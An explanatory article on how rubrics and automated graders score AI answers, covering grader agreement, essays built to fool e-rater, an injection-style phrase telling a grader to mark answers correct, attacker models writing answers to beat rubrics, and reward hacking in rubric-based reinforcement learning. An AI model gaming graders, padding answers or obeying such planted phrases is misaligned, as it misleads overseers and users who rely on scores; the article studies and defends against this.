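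One of the best rubrics, for a question about a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, has 14 criteria. If graders applied all 37 shared criteria to every answer, this shorter rubric did better because it fit the question. The test was also fairly easy for question-specific criteria. A model wrote each bad answer by following rubrics for unrelated questions, so many of these answers probably missed the point altogether. Telling two competent answers apart is harder, and this experiment doesn't show which rubric does that best.

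Dhole also had a model write question-specific rubrics, which graders then applied to the physicians' answers. The resulting scores had a rank correlation with those from the physicians' own rubrics of 0.43 when the model was given only the question, and 0.55 when it was also given rubrics for similar questions. But adding those rubrics led the model to write more overlapping criteria. For the woman in labour, one criterion gives 10 points for advising urgent transfer if complications arise, and another deducts 10 for failing to stress it, so the same advice counts twice.

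The rubric that the model wrote for this case from the question alone has a more basic fault, because it deducts points for good behaviour. For example, an answer loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management" of complications without professional care. The five positive criteria are worth 17 points in total and the five negative ones are worth −17, but the negative ones also describe things a good answer does. If the grader applies the criteria literally, a perfect answer scores zero. Mistakes of this kind may explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics the model wrote from the question alone, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

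### More levels

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short answers to science questions with two, three or five possible verdicts. Agreement with the expert labels fell from 76% with two verdicts to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The grader most often confused "correct" with "partially correct".

With more verdicts to choose from, the grader would also have left more doubtful answers for people to grade. Deng and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer and accepted a verdict only if enough of the runs agreed. With two verdicts, requiring more agreement raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% and would have left 14% of the answers for people to grade. With five, it raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1% and would have left 46%.

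The five verdicts include "contradictory" and "irrelevant", which are different ways of being wrong rather than levels of quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence about sorting answers into categories than about using a finer scale.

### Do the two kinds of granularity explain the conflict?

The two studies tested different changes, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though one seems to favour a finer rubric and the other a coarser one. Dhole changed the criteria and kept every verdict a yes or no, while Deng and colleagues kept one judgment per answer and changed the number of possible verdicts. They also measured success differently, with Dhole counting how often the grader preferred the better answer and Deng and colleagues counting exact matches.

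The choice of measure alone can reverse the result, as it did when raters added pluses and minuses to their marks for Georgia's essays. Suppose a grader's impressions of quality correlate at 0.80 with an expert's, and both sets of impressions are normally distributed. If both grade pass or fail and each passes half the answers, they agree on 80% of answers, but their verdicts correlate at only 0.59. If both use a 100-point scale, they will rarely give exactly the same mark, but their marks will correlate at almost 0.80.

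Rao and Callison-Burch found something like this in the full set of 100 chatbot replies. Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On four criteria with four or five levels, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time, but it was within one level on 85% to 93% of replies, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.79. Naturalness, which has four levels, had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.72, against a kappa of 0.64 for factual accuracy. These aren't strictly comparable, because the weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one. With only one yes-or-no criterion, we can't tell whether its format or its subject made it easier to match.

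The distinction between criteria and levels therefore removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't show that more criteria are better. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. They scored the same texts with one overall mark, with a separate mark for each trait, and with a checklist. The table shows each method's agreement with human scores, again as a quadratic weighted kappa.

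| Grader | Essays: overall | Essays: traits | Essays: checklist | Summaries: overall | Summaries: traits | Summaries: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Scoring separate traits worked best on essays for all four graders, but worst on summaries for three of them. A checklist beat the overall mark in six of the eight comparisons, sometimes by very little. Only the smallest grader did better with both traits and checklists than with an overall mark on both essays and summaries, which would make sense if weaker models need more guidance. The two Llama models' trait results for summaries are identical to four decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.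 All four models are now old.

None of these experiments varied the number of criteria and the number of levels independently on the same answers. Until someone does, the choice should depend on how people will use the score. Extra levels are useful for ranking answers, but they add little if the only decision is whether an answer passes. Extra criteria seem worth adding when they describe something the particular task requires.

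### Minor criteria and strong answers

Adding criteria to a rubric usually means adding less important ones. Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether graders agree as much on these as on the essential ones. They used the reports mentioned earlier, which three AI research tools wrote in response to 65 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash judged every report.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
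|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 330 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 474 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core) | 127 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The least important criteria had the lowest agreement. This disagreement has a limited effect on the total score because these criteria carry only 20% of the points, although they make up 35% of the criteria. The effect would be larger if all criteria had equal weights.

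The graders' agreement also depended on which system they were grading. Kappa was 0.654 for the weakest of the three, Grok3 DeepSearch, but 0.398 for the strongest, Gemini Deep Research, and 0.314 on that system's core criteria. This is partly because a strong system meets most criteria, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 59% for the strongest system and 51% for the weakest. If chance agreement had been 51% for both, the strongest system's kappa would have been about 0.50, so the difference in chance agreement explains roughly two-fifths of the gap, and the rest comes from the graders disagreeing more often on the strongest system. Across all three systems, Gemini-3-Flash was the more lenient grader in three-quarters of the disagreements.

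This matters most when a benchmark compares the leading systems. Both graders put the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 questions. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded (p = 0.003) but not when Gemini-3-Flash did (p = 0.219). Experts didn't judge these criteria, so the results can't show which grader was right.

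### One call per criterion or one call for all

An automated grader can judge the whole rubric in one call or use a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls are meant to reduce the halo effect, because the grader can't see its earlier verdicts. They don't remove it entirely, since the grader still reads the whole answer each time and may form the same general impression. Separate calls also cost more. Grading the research reports took 5,586 calls and cost $130, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for about $112.

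Judging criteria separately can also cause mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade students' answers to university chemistry questions. One question's rubric gives 2 points for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and a separate criterion gives 1 point for a partial explanation. The human graders gave the partial credit to about 17% of students. On a test set of 32 answers, the automated grader agreed with them about the partial credit only 5 times (kappa = −0.385).

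A likely cause is that a full explanation also contains a partial one. A grader shown only the "partially explains" criterion, and not the separate one for full explanations, may give an excellent answer 3 points instead of 2. A similar criterion on another question had a kappa of only 0.108. The author could reword the criterion as "gives a partial but not a full explanation", or combine the two into one criterion with three levels.

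Little direct evidence shows whether grading all criteria together or separately is more accurate. Hong and colleagues developed a method that fills in a whole checklist at once, with quotations from the text as evidence. On essays, its agreement with human scores was between 0.68 and 0.72, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for separate calls on each trait, and it used fewer tokens. But it used human-scored essays to adjust its results, which the other method did not. Dhole suggests that judging all the criteria together may require a larger model. Grading one category at a time, as Krumdick and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise for long rubrics because it keeps related criteria together.

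### Anchoring scores with expert examples

An automated grader can use expert-scored answers in its prompt much as human markers use benchmark papers. In the chemistry experiment, adding five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. In a separate run, using 20 examples brought little further benefit.

Examples don't help every grader. When Rao and Callison-Burch removed the three examples from the prompt for grading chatbot replies, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 2.1 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. They ran each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

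Expert scores can also correct the results after grading. Hong and colleagues used 200 human-scored texts to learn how the grader's marks on each trait correspond to human scores, and to match the spread of those scores. Bar examiners do something similar when they convert essay marks to the multiple-choice scale. With Hong and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1 8B reached an agreement of 0.68 on essays, compared with 0.20 when it gave only an overall mark. They report that the correction alone doesn't account for the improvement.

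This works for an essay test in which thousands of students are marked on the same scale. It is hard to apply to benchmarks such as PRBench, where every question has its own rubric, because nobody will score 200 answers to the wiretapping question alone. There, builders could have experts score a few answers to each question and put them in the grader's prompt, but these examples should include more than one good approach. Otherwise the grader may favor answers that resemble the expert's.

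### Criteria that a program can check

Some criteria don't need a language model's judgment. A short program can check whether a spreadsheet's totals come from formulas or are typed in, and it will give the same result every time. The rubric in *FrontierFinance* rejects a spreadsheet containing only fixed values, so a program could apply that part before grading starts.

Numerical criteria are good candidates too. In the research reports, the two graders disagreed on 11 of 30 verdicts about quantities (37%), against 21% of verdicts overall. Gemini-3-Flash also recognised only 14% of the chatbot replies labelled too long. A word count would do better if the rubric's author could set a sensible limit for each question.

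But a program can only check what its author thought to specify. Krumdick and colleagues found that AI agents often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible figures. A program that only compared the two sides would pass these balance sheets. Programs can make even simpler mistakes with prose. For example, a search for the word "hospital" in advice about a baby's fever would accept "there is no need to go to hospital".

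For written answers, it therefore makes sense to combine a language model with a program. The model can extract a dose or a date from the answer, and the program can check it against the permitted range, although the model may still extract the wrong number. Hong and colleagues require their grader to support its verdicts with evidence from the text, and they use a program to check that evidence against the text where possible. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the verdict.

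## Altered answers: does the score fall when the answer gets worse?

Another way to test a rubric is to change the answer while keeping the rubric and grader the same. A valid score should fall if the change removes the correct content and stay about the same if it only rewords the answer. The test doesn't need expert marks, because whoever alters the answer knows whether it got worse.

### Essays written to fool a scoring program

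The idea comes from essay marking. E-rater, a scoring program from ETS, measures features such as grammar errors, sentence variety, and word length and rarity, then combines them with weights chosen to match human scores. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and programmers to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved.

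NCTE (2013), an American association of English teachers that opposes machine scoring, summarises the results. Human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of them only 65% of the time. Its scores were too high more often than too low. It gave the top mark of 6 to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs, or that borrowed key phrases from the question and agreed with it instead of analysing it. It gave low scores to essays that deserved better but had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

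*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three students wrote in 2014. The program takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One essay that scored 6 includes the phrase "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". A practice version of the US graduate school admission test scored 38 such essays and gave 16 of them a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long.

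ETS then tested the generator on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 nonsense essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, scored many of them lower but still far too high. Cahill and colleagues therefore trained a separate detector, which told nonsense from genuine essays without a single mistake on 41,260 test essays. Among 434,656 real examination essays it flagged only 90, and human raters had given all but one of those a score of 1 or lower. (The abstract says 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks.)

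ETS had already added a flag for repeated paragraphs after the 2001 challenge. In high-stakes tests, flagged essays usually go to a human rater. Perelman objects that the new detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no candidate can run the generator in an examination room. Candidates can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he doubts that the detector would catch this. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman considers 5% too small a change to settle the matter, since that is 10 words in a 200-word essay.

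Language-model graders are harder to fool with nonsense. Deng and colleagues replaced students' science answers with fixed phrases, such as "solution" or an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct. Their grader rejected more than 90% of these. In some of the other cases, it seems to have credited the student with an explanation that appeared only in the reference answer. None of the phrases contained science, so the experiment doesn't show how the grader would handle a plausible wrong answer. Nagl concludes that no rubric-based automated grader is yet robust to manipulation, such as padding a legal answer or citing fake authorities in it.

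Deng and colleagues also made changes to the answers that were supposed to be harmless. Paraphrasing hardly affected the grader's accuracy, but replacing words with synonyms reduced it more than any other change. In two cases they examined, the replacement had altered the meaning or broken the grammar, so the lower scores may have been correct. Anyone who runs such a test has to check that the reworded answers still mean the same thing.

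### Negating, deleting and padding

In *RubricRobustness*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered models' answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. They tested two benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench (which uses real requests from chatbot users).

The answer to the wiretapping question, which scored 22 out of 50, shows how each alteration should affect the score. The verdicts below are the ones a grader who made no mistakes would give.

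| Alteration | Example | Effect on points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Move to dismiss the indictment" becomes "Ask the judge to throw out the indictment" | None | 0.44 |
| Negation | The First Amendment "does not protect" people who record police | Loses 10 for the right to record and 10 for the ground for dismissal | 0.04 |
| Deletion | Removes the sentence about the driveway | Loses 7 | 0.30 |
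| Deletion | Removes the reference to State v. Gerring | Avoids the 5-point penalty | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant addition | Adds "New Hampshire joined the Union in 1788" | None | 0.44 |

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu found that scores fell sharply as they negated more sentences, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the slope is the change from negating no sentences to negating all of them, negating half would lower a HealthBench score by about 0.19. An answer that started at 0.40 would lose nearly half its score, but one that started at 0.80 would lose only about a quarter, even though half of its advice to the patient had been reversed.

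Irrelevant sentences had much less effect. The alteration often had to reach more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu treat this as a weakness, but whether it is one depends on what the score is for. In the example, the sentence about 1788 does not lower the score because none of the seven criteria concerns relevance. That is reasonable if the score measures how much of the law the answer covers, but less so if it measures how useful the memo is to a lawyer who has to find the argument among pages of state history. A 5-point penalty for irrelevant material would lower the score to 0.34, although graders would then have to agree on what is irrelevant.

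The total score can also hide grading mistakes. Suppose a grader noticed that the negated answer no longer stated the right to record, but still gave 10 points for recommending dismissal under the First Amendment because the answer contained those words. The score would fall from 0.44 to 0.24, which would suggest that the grader had caught the change, even though one of the two verdicts was wrong. Checking the verdict on each criterion that the alteration should affect seems better than relying on the average fall in score.

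### When the honest answer is "the evidence doesn't say"

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by having a model write the worse answer after reading the rubric. Each of their 169 tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that the documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain what is missing. The test has four steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
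2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared in advance.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against a list of the claims that the documents do and don't allow.

The rubric fails if the attacking answer makes a forbidden claim and scores at least as high as the honest one.

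In one task, the answer must be a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 15 points for a percentage with one decimal place, 15 for avoiding any expression of uncertainty, and 20 for giving 0.0% for prevention because there were no trials. The attacking answer said 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that no probability could be estimated, scored 36.

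Such failures were much less common across the whole benchmark. The table shows the share of rubrics that failed for each of six models, out of the eleven tested, along with two fixed comparisons.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
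| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| One generic rubric asking for a decisive, well-cited answer | | 64% |
| Rubrics based on the lists of allowed claims | | 0% |

The figures for the 150 tasks are the better guide to how often this happens. Qin and colleagues chose the 45 hard tasks because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, so high failure rates were expected. When three models wrote new rubrics for the hard tasks, their failure rates fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Failures were also concentrated in certain kinds of task. For three Claude models, 52% to 60% of rubrics failed when the documents contained too little evidence, but none failed when the documents plainly contradicted the question.

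Even the overall rates are uncertain, because they depend on which model checks for forbidden claims. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. One of the researchers agreed with Claude Opus 5 on 38 of 40 answers, but that is one person's judgment of a small sample.

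The rubrics and the final check used the same lists, which partly explains the 0% in the last row. The result still shows that someone who knows what the evidence supports can grade the tasks safely. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence was not enough. It lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, and the smaller drops for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol could be due to chance.

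Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed at least as often as the generic one. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claim to make. Question-specific criteria did best in Dhole's experiment, but physicians wrote them, and specific criteria help only if they are correct.

### Rewriting criteria that a wrong answer can meet

The criteria most likely to fail these tests give points for naming a topic, including a section or stating a number, whether or not the content is correct. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually leaves its topic in place, and a wrong figure still counts as a stated number, so the answer keeps its points. Aich and colleagues' hackable criterion, which counted ten pros and ten cons, has the same fault.

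Suppose a borrower wants to know whether to repay a $200,000 mortgage over 30 years or 15. The interest rate is 6% in both cases, and the borrower can pay at most $1,500 a month. A bad answer might read:

> The 30-year loan costs $1,099 a month. A 15-year loan would save you very little interest. Risks: house prices can fall.

| What the criterion checks | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
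| A number | "States the monthly payment on the 30-year loan" | "States that the 30-year loan costs $1,199 a month, within $5" |
| A topic | "Discusses how the term affects the interest paid" | "States that the 15-year loan saves about $128,000 in interest" |
| A section | "Includes a section on risks" | "Warns that the 15-year loan costs about $1,688 a month, which is more than the borrower can pay" |

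The bad answer meets all three original criteria and none of the rewritten ones. The $5 allowance lets an answer that rounds differently pass the first criterion. That criterion should also require a single final figure, so that an answer can't get the points by listing $1,099, $1,199 and $1,299.

Requiring a specific value makes a rubric worse if the value is wrong. The ivermectin rubric required the answer 0.0%, so it penalised the honest answer. A better criterion would be "States that the documents include no trials of prevention, so they can't support a probability". The 30 points for giving a percentage and sounding certain should also be removed, even though the user asked for both, because an honest answer can't earn them.

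When several legal arguments would be sound, the criterion can list the errors that would make an argument fail. Requiring a particular argument would make the criterion rigid.

### Deliberate attacks and ordinary answers

A successful attack shows that a rubric has a weakness, but not that ordinary answers benefit from it. Qin and colleagues ran a small test without an attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, a Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, which a Claude Opus model had written. The highest-scoring answer was honest in all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. The other 5 tasks had none, so the overall rate of dishonest selections was 28%, compared with 44% for a random choice. Thirteen tasks are too few to rule out a failure rate of 20%, but the result suggests that a rubric an attacker can beat may still be useful for choosing among answers that weren't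 written to exploit it.

The evidence from essay marking is less reassuring. Perelman cites ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored graduate admission essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. They suggested that one reason might be coaching schools that teach candidates to memorise long, well-structured passages, which a human reader might recognise as off topic. The 90 essays flagged by the ETS detector don't show how common memorised passages are, because the detector is designed to catch the kind of nonsense the generator produces, and memorised passages make sense.

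The danger therefore depends on whether the writer knows how the scoring works and benefits from a higher score. Candidates who pay for coaching may have both the knowledge and the incentive. A model trained on rubric scores doesn't need access to the rubric, because training reinforces whatever earns points.

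## Training experiments: what models learn when rewarded by a rubric

All the main experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization to turn rubric scores into changes in the model. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. An automated grader judges each answer against the rubric, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score.
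3. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The procedure adjusts the model so that the wording of answers with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the wording of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers for the parent of the feverish baby, and the grader applies the 45-point rubric without mistakes.

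| What the answer contains | Points | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the advice to get urgent care | 35 | 78% | +0.96 |
| Urgent care and all five important points | 35 | 78% | +0.96 |
| Three important points and all five minor ones | 25 | 56% | −0.58 |
| Urgent care and two important points | 20 | 44% | −1.35 |

This step reinforces the answer that doesn't recommend urgent care as much as the safe answer next to it. It most strongly discourages a short answer that would get the baby to a doctor. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so any padding in a high-scoring answer also becomes more likely.

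In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) relate reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Later, strong optimisation leads the model to write unusual answers, for which the score is a poor guide to quality.

### When the grader makes mistakes

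A model's score can rise without its answers improving if the grader gives credit for criteria the answers don't meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scale AI researchers measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics written by language models. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the grader from the cheap GPT-4o-mini to the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded a sample of answers with the same rubrics, but these grades didn't affect the training.

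The main measure covers only criteria that the training grader has newly marked as met since the last check. It is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger versions of the model (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed much the same rise when GPT-4o-mini graded their medical answers.

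Mistakes can make up a larger share of what is new simply because real improvements run out. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini did improve at first. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

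When tested against medical experts on ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3, not far below GPT-OSS-120B (80.2) and the panel members (about 80 each). But it gave about seven times as many false credits during training. Agreement with experts on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how a grader will perform once a model has learned what it accepts.

The researchers had language models sort all 53,447 false credits by cause and found three recurring mistakes. The examples are invented.

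| Mistake | Share | The criterion requires | The grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Says to take the baby's temperature and to call a doctor if it is 38°C or higher" | "Take the baby's temperature" |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Says not to give medicine before a doctor has seen the baby" | "A doctor can advise you about medicine" |
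| Matching the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | "States that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care" | "Fever in young babies can be worrying" |

In almost a third of all cases, a criterion joined two requirements and the grader checked only one. Splitting such criteria, as the usual drafting rules require, might prevent many of these mistakes. The stronger grader made fewer mistakes, but both graders made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

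Regular checks by the panel of three frontier models are expensive, so the researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and calculated how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked.

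In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the medical rubric was in its prompt, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without the rubric. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, but it lacked information about which points to include, and training supplied only part of that.

### When the grader is right and the answer still gets worse

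A better grader can't reward or penalise what the rubric leaves out. To look for such gaps, the researchers had the panel of three judges compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
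|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had a generic rubric, although the researchers call their judgments rubric-free. They rated the five qualities before giving an overall mark, and they were told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it also favours the untrained model, whose answers averaged about 2,100 characters, compared with 5,800 after training.

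The rubrics help to explain the extra length. A language model classified 12,956 criteria by what they check, and presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight. The study's figure for absence criteria, 8.6%, also includes checks of truth, such as whether an answer contains any medically incorrect statement. (The remaining 1.1% fit neither group.)

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
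|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoidance of a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Truth of the content | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Criteria that an answer can meet by naming a topic are the easiest to exploit in deliberate tests, but they carry little weight here. Almost half the weight is on criteria that require specific statements, such as one about how blood plasma changes in pregnancy. These presence criteria check that the right statement is there, but not that the rest of the answer is true. Answers that met more of them tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). The criteria seem to have led the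 model to make more claims, some of them wrong, without making each claim less reliable.

The researchers did not train a model on rubrics with more absence criteria, and they describe the link with lower quality as correlational. They also compared the two models on HealthBench prompts, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria and checks of truth. The overall rating fell by 0.24 on these prompts, compared with 1.02 on the original ones. But the model had been trained on the same rubrics as before, so the smaller fall doesn't show that training with more absence criteria would have reduced the decline.

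### Is addition to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal and attributes it to the way the points are added. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from the same collection of rubrics, using the usual sum of points as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, including whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The training used none of the HealthBench criteria.

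Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs and in a model twice the size. In a repeat of the experiment, it had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. One test prompt was only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid an emergency referral so wordy that it distracts the parent.

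The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses the conjunctive groups and failure clauses described earlier, with two to five groups per rubric. In practice, the grader reads a paragraph describing each group and returns one verdict for it, without multiplying separate verdicts together. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turns 32 criteria into four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. The 59-point group requires the answer to send the patient for urgent care, but an answer that fails only this group still scores 75%.

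Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Plain sum | Same criteria in groups | Full ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Names a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Names only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Adds a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
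| Deletes the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Harmless rewording changes the reward by about a point, so only larger changes are informative. The sum gives substantial credit for naming an item, which fits the argument that a model in training will pick up easy points first. Grouping removes this credit, and the failure clauses heavily penalize a needless test. But deleting the most important advice barely lowers any of the three rewards. With grouping, this is probably because a small model rarely completes a group, and deleting advice from a group that has already failed loses no points.

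The next table shows the models after training. Each trained model's figures are averages over three runs, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Plain sum with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
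| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Full ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full ProRubric with one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The full method recovered 10.8 points and still scored well below the untrained model. The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no value, and penalised needless tests, but none of these changes helped.

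### Length, graders and data

Several controls test other explanations. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so trimming very long answers isn't enough. Length may still cause some of the harm, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning, leaving coverage at 28.4.

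GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, ranked eleven of the models similarly to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (rank correlation 0.84). But it scored plain grouping slightly higher than the full method (22.4 against 20.3), so the advantage of rewriting the groups is uncertain. When the judge came from the same model family as the training grader, the measured drop in appropriateness was only 8 points, so evaluating a trained model with a judge closely related to its training grader may miss most of the decline.

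To check the training data, the researchers trained the model to imitate a published set of sample answers from the same rubric collection. Each answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric, so the data itself was not harmful. Imitation did better than every rubric reward on these medical measures, but it lowered the model's score by 5.7 points on medical licensing questions and by 5.1 points on a graduate science test.

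### Weighing the two explanations

The grouping experiment is good evidence that the way criterion scores are added matters. The criteria stayed the same, the gain appeared in the average of three runs, and a larger model gained 11.4 points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has correlational evidence that missing criteria matter, because its experiments did not change the rubrics.

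But the other study's results also support that case. Adding one criterion to the plain sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. The criterion covered whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, and it was worth between a sixth and a third of all the points. It is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so it was likely to help. Combining it with ProRubric raised appropriateness by 17.1 points, compared with 19.0 for the sum of the two separate gains. We would expect roughly this result if summing the points and leaving out criteria each lowered appropriateness separately.

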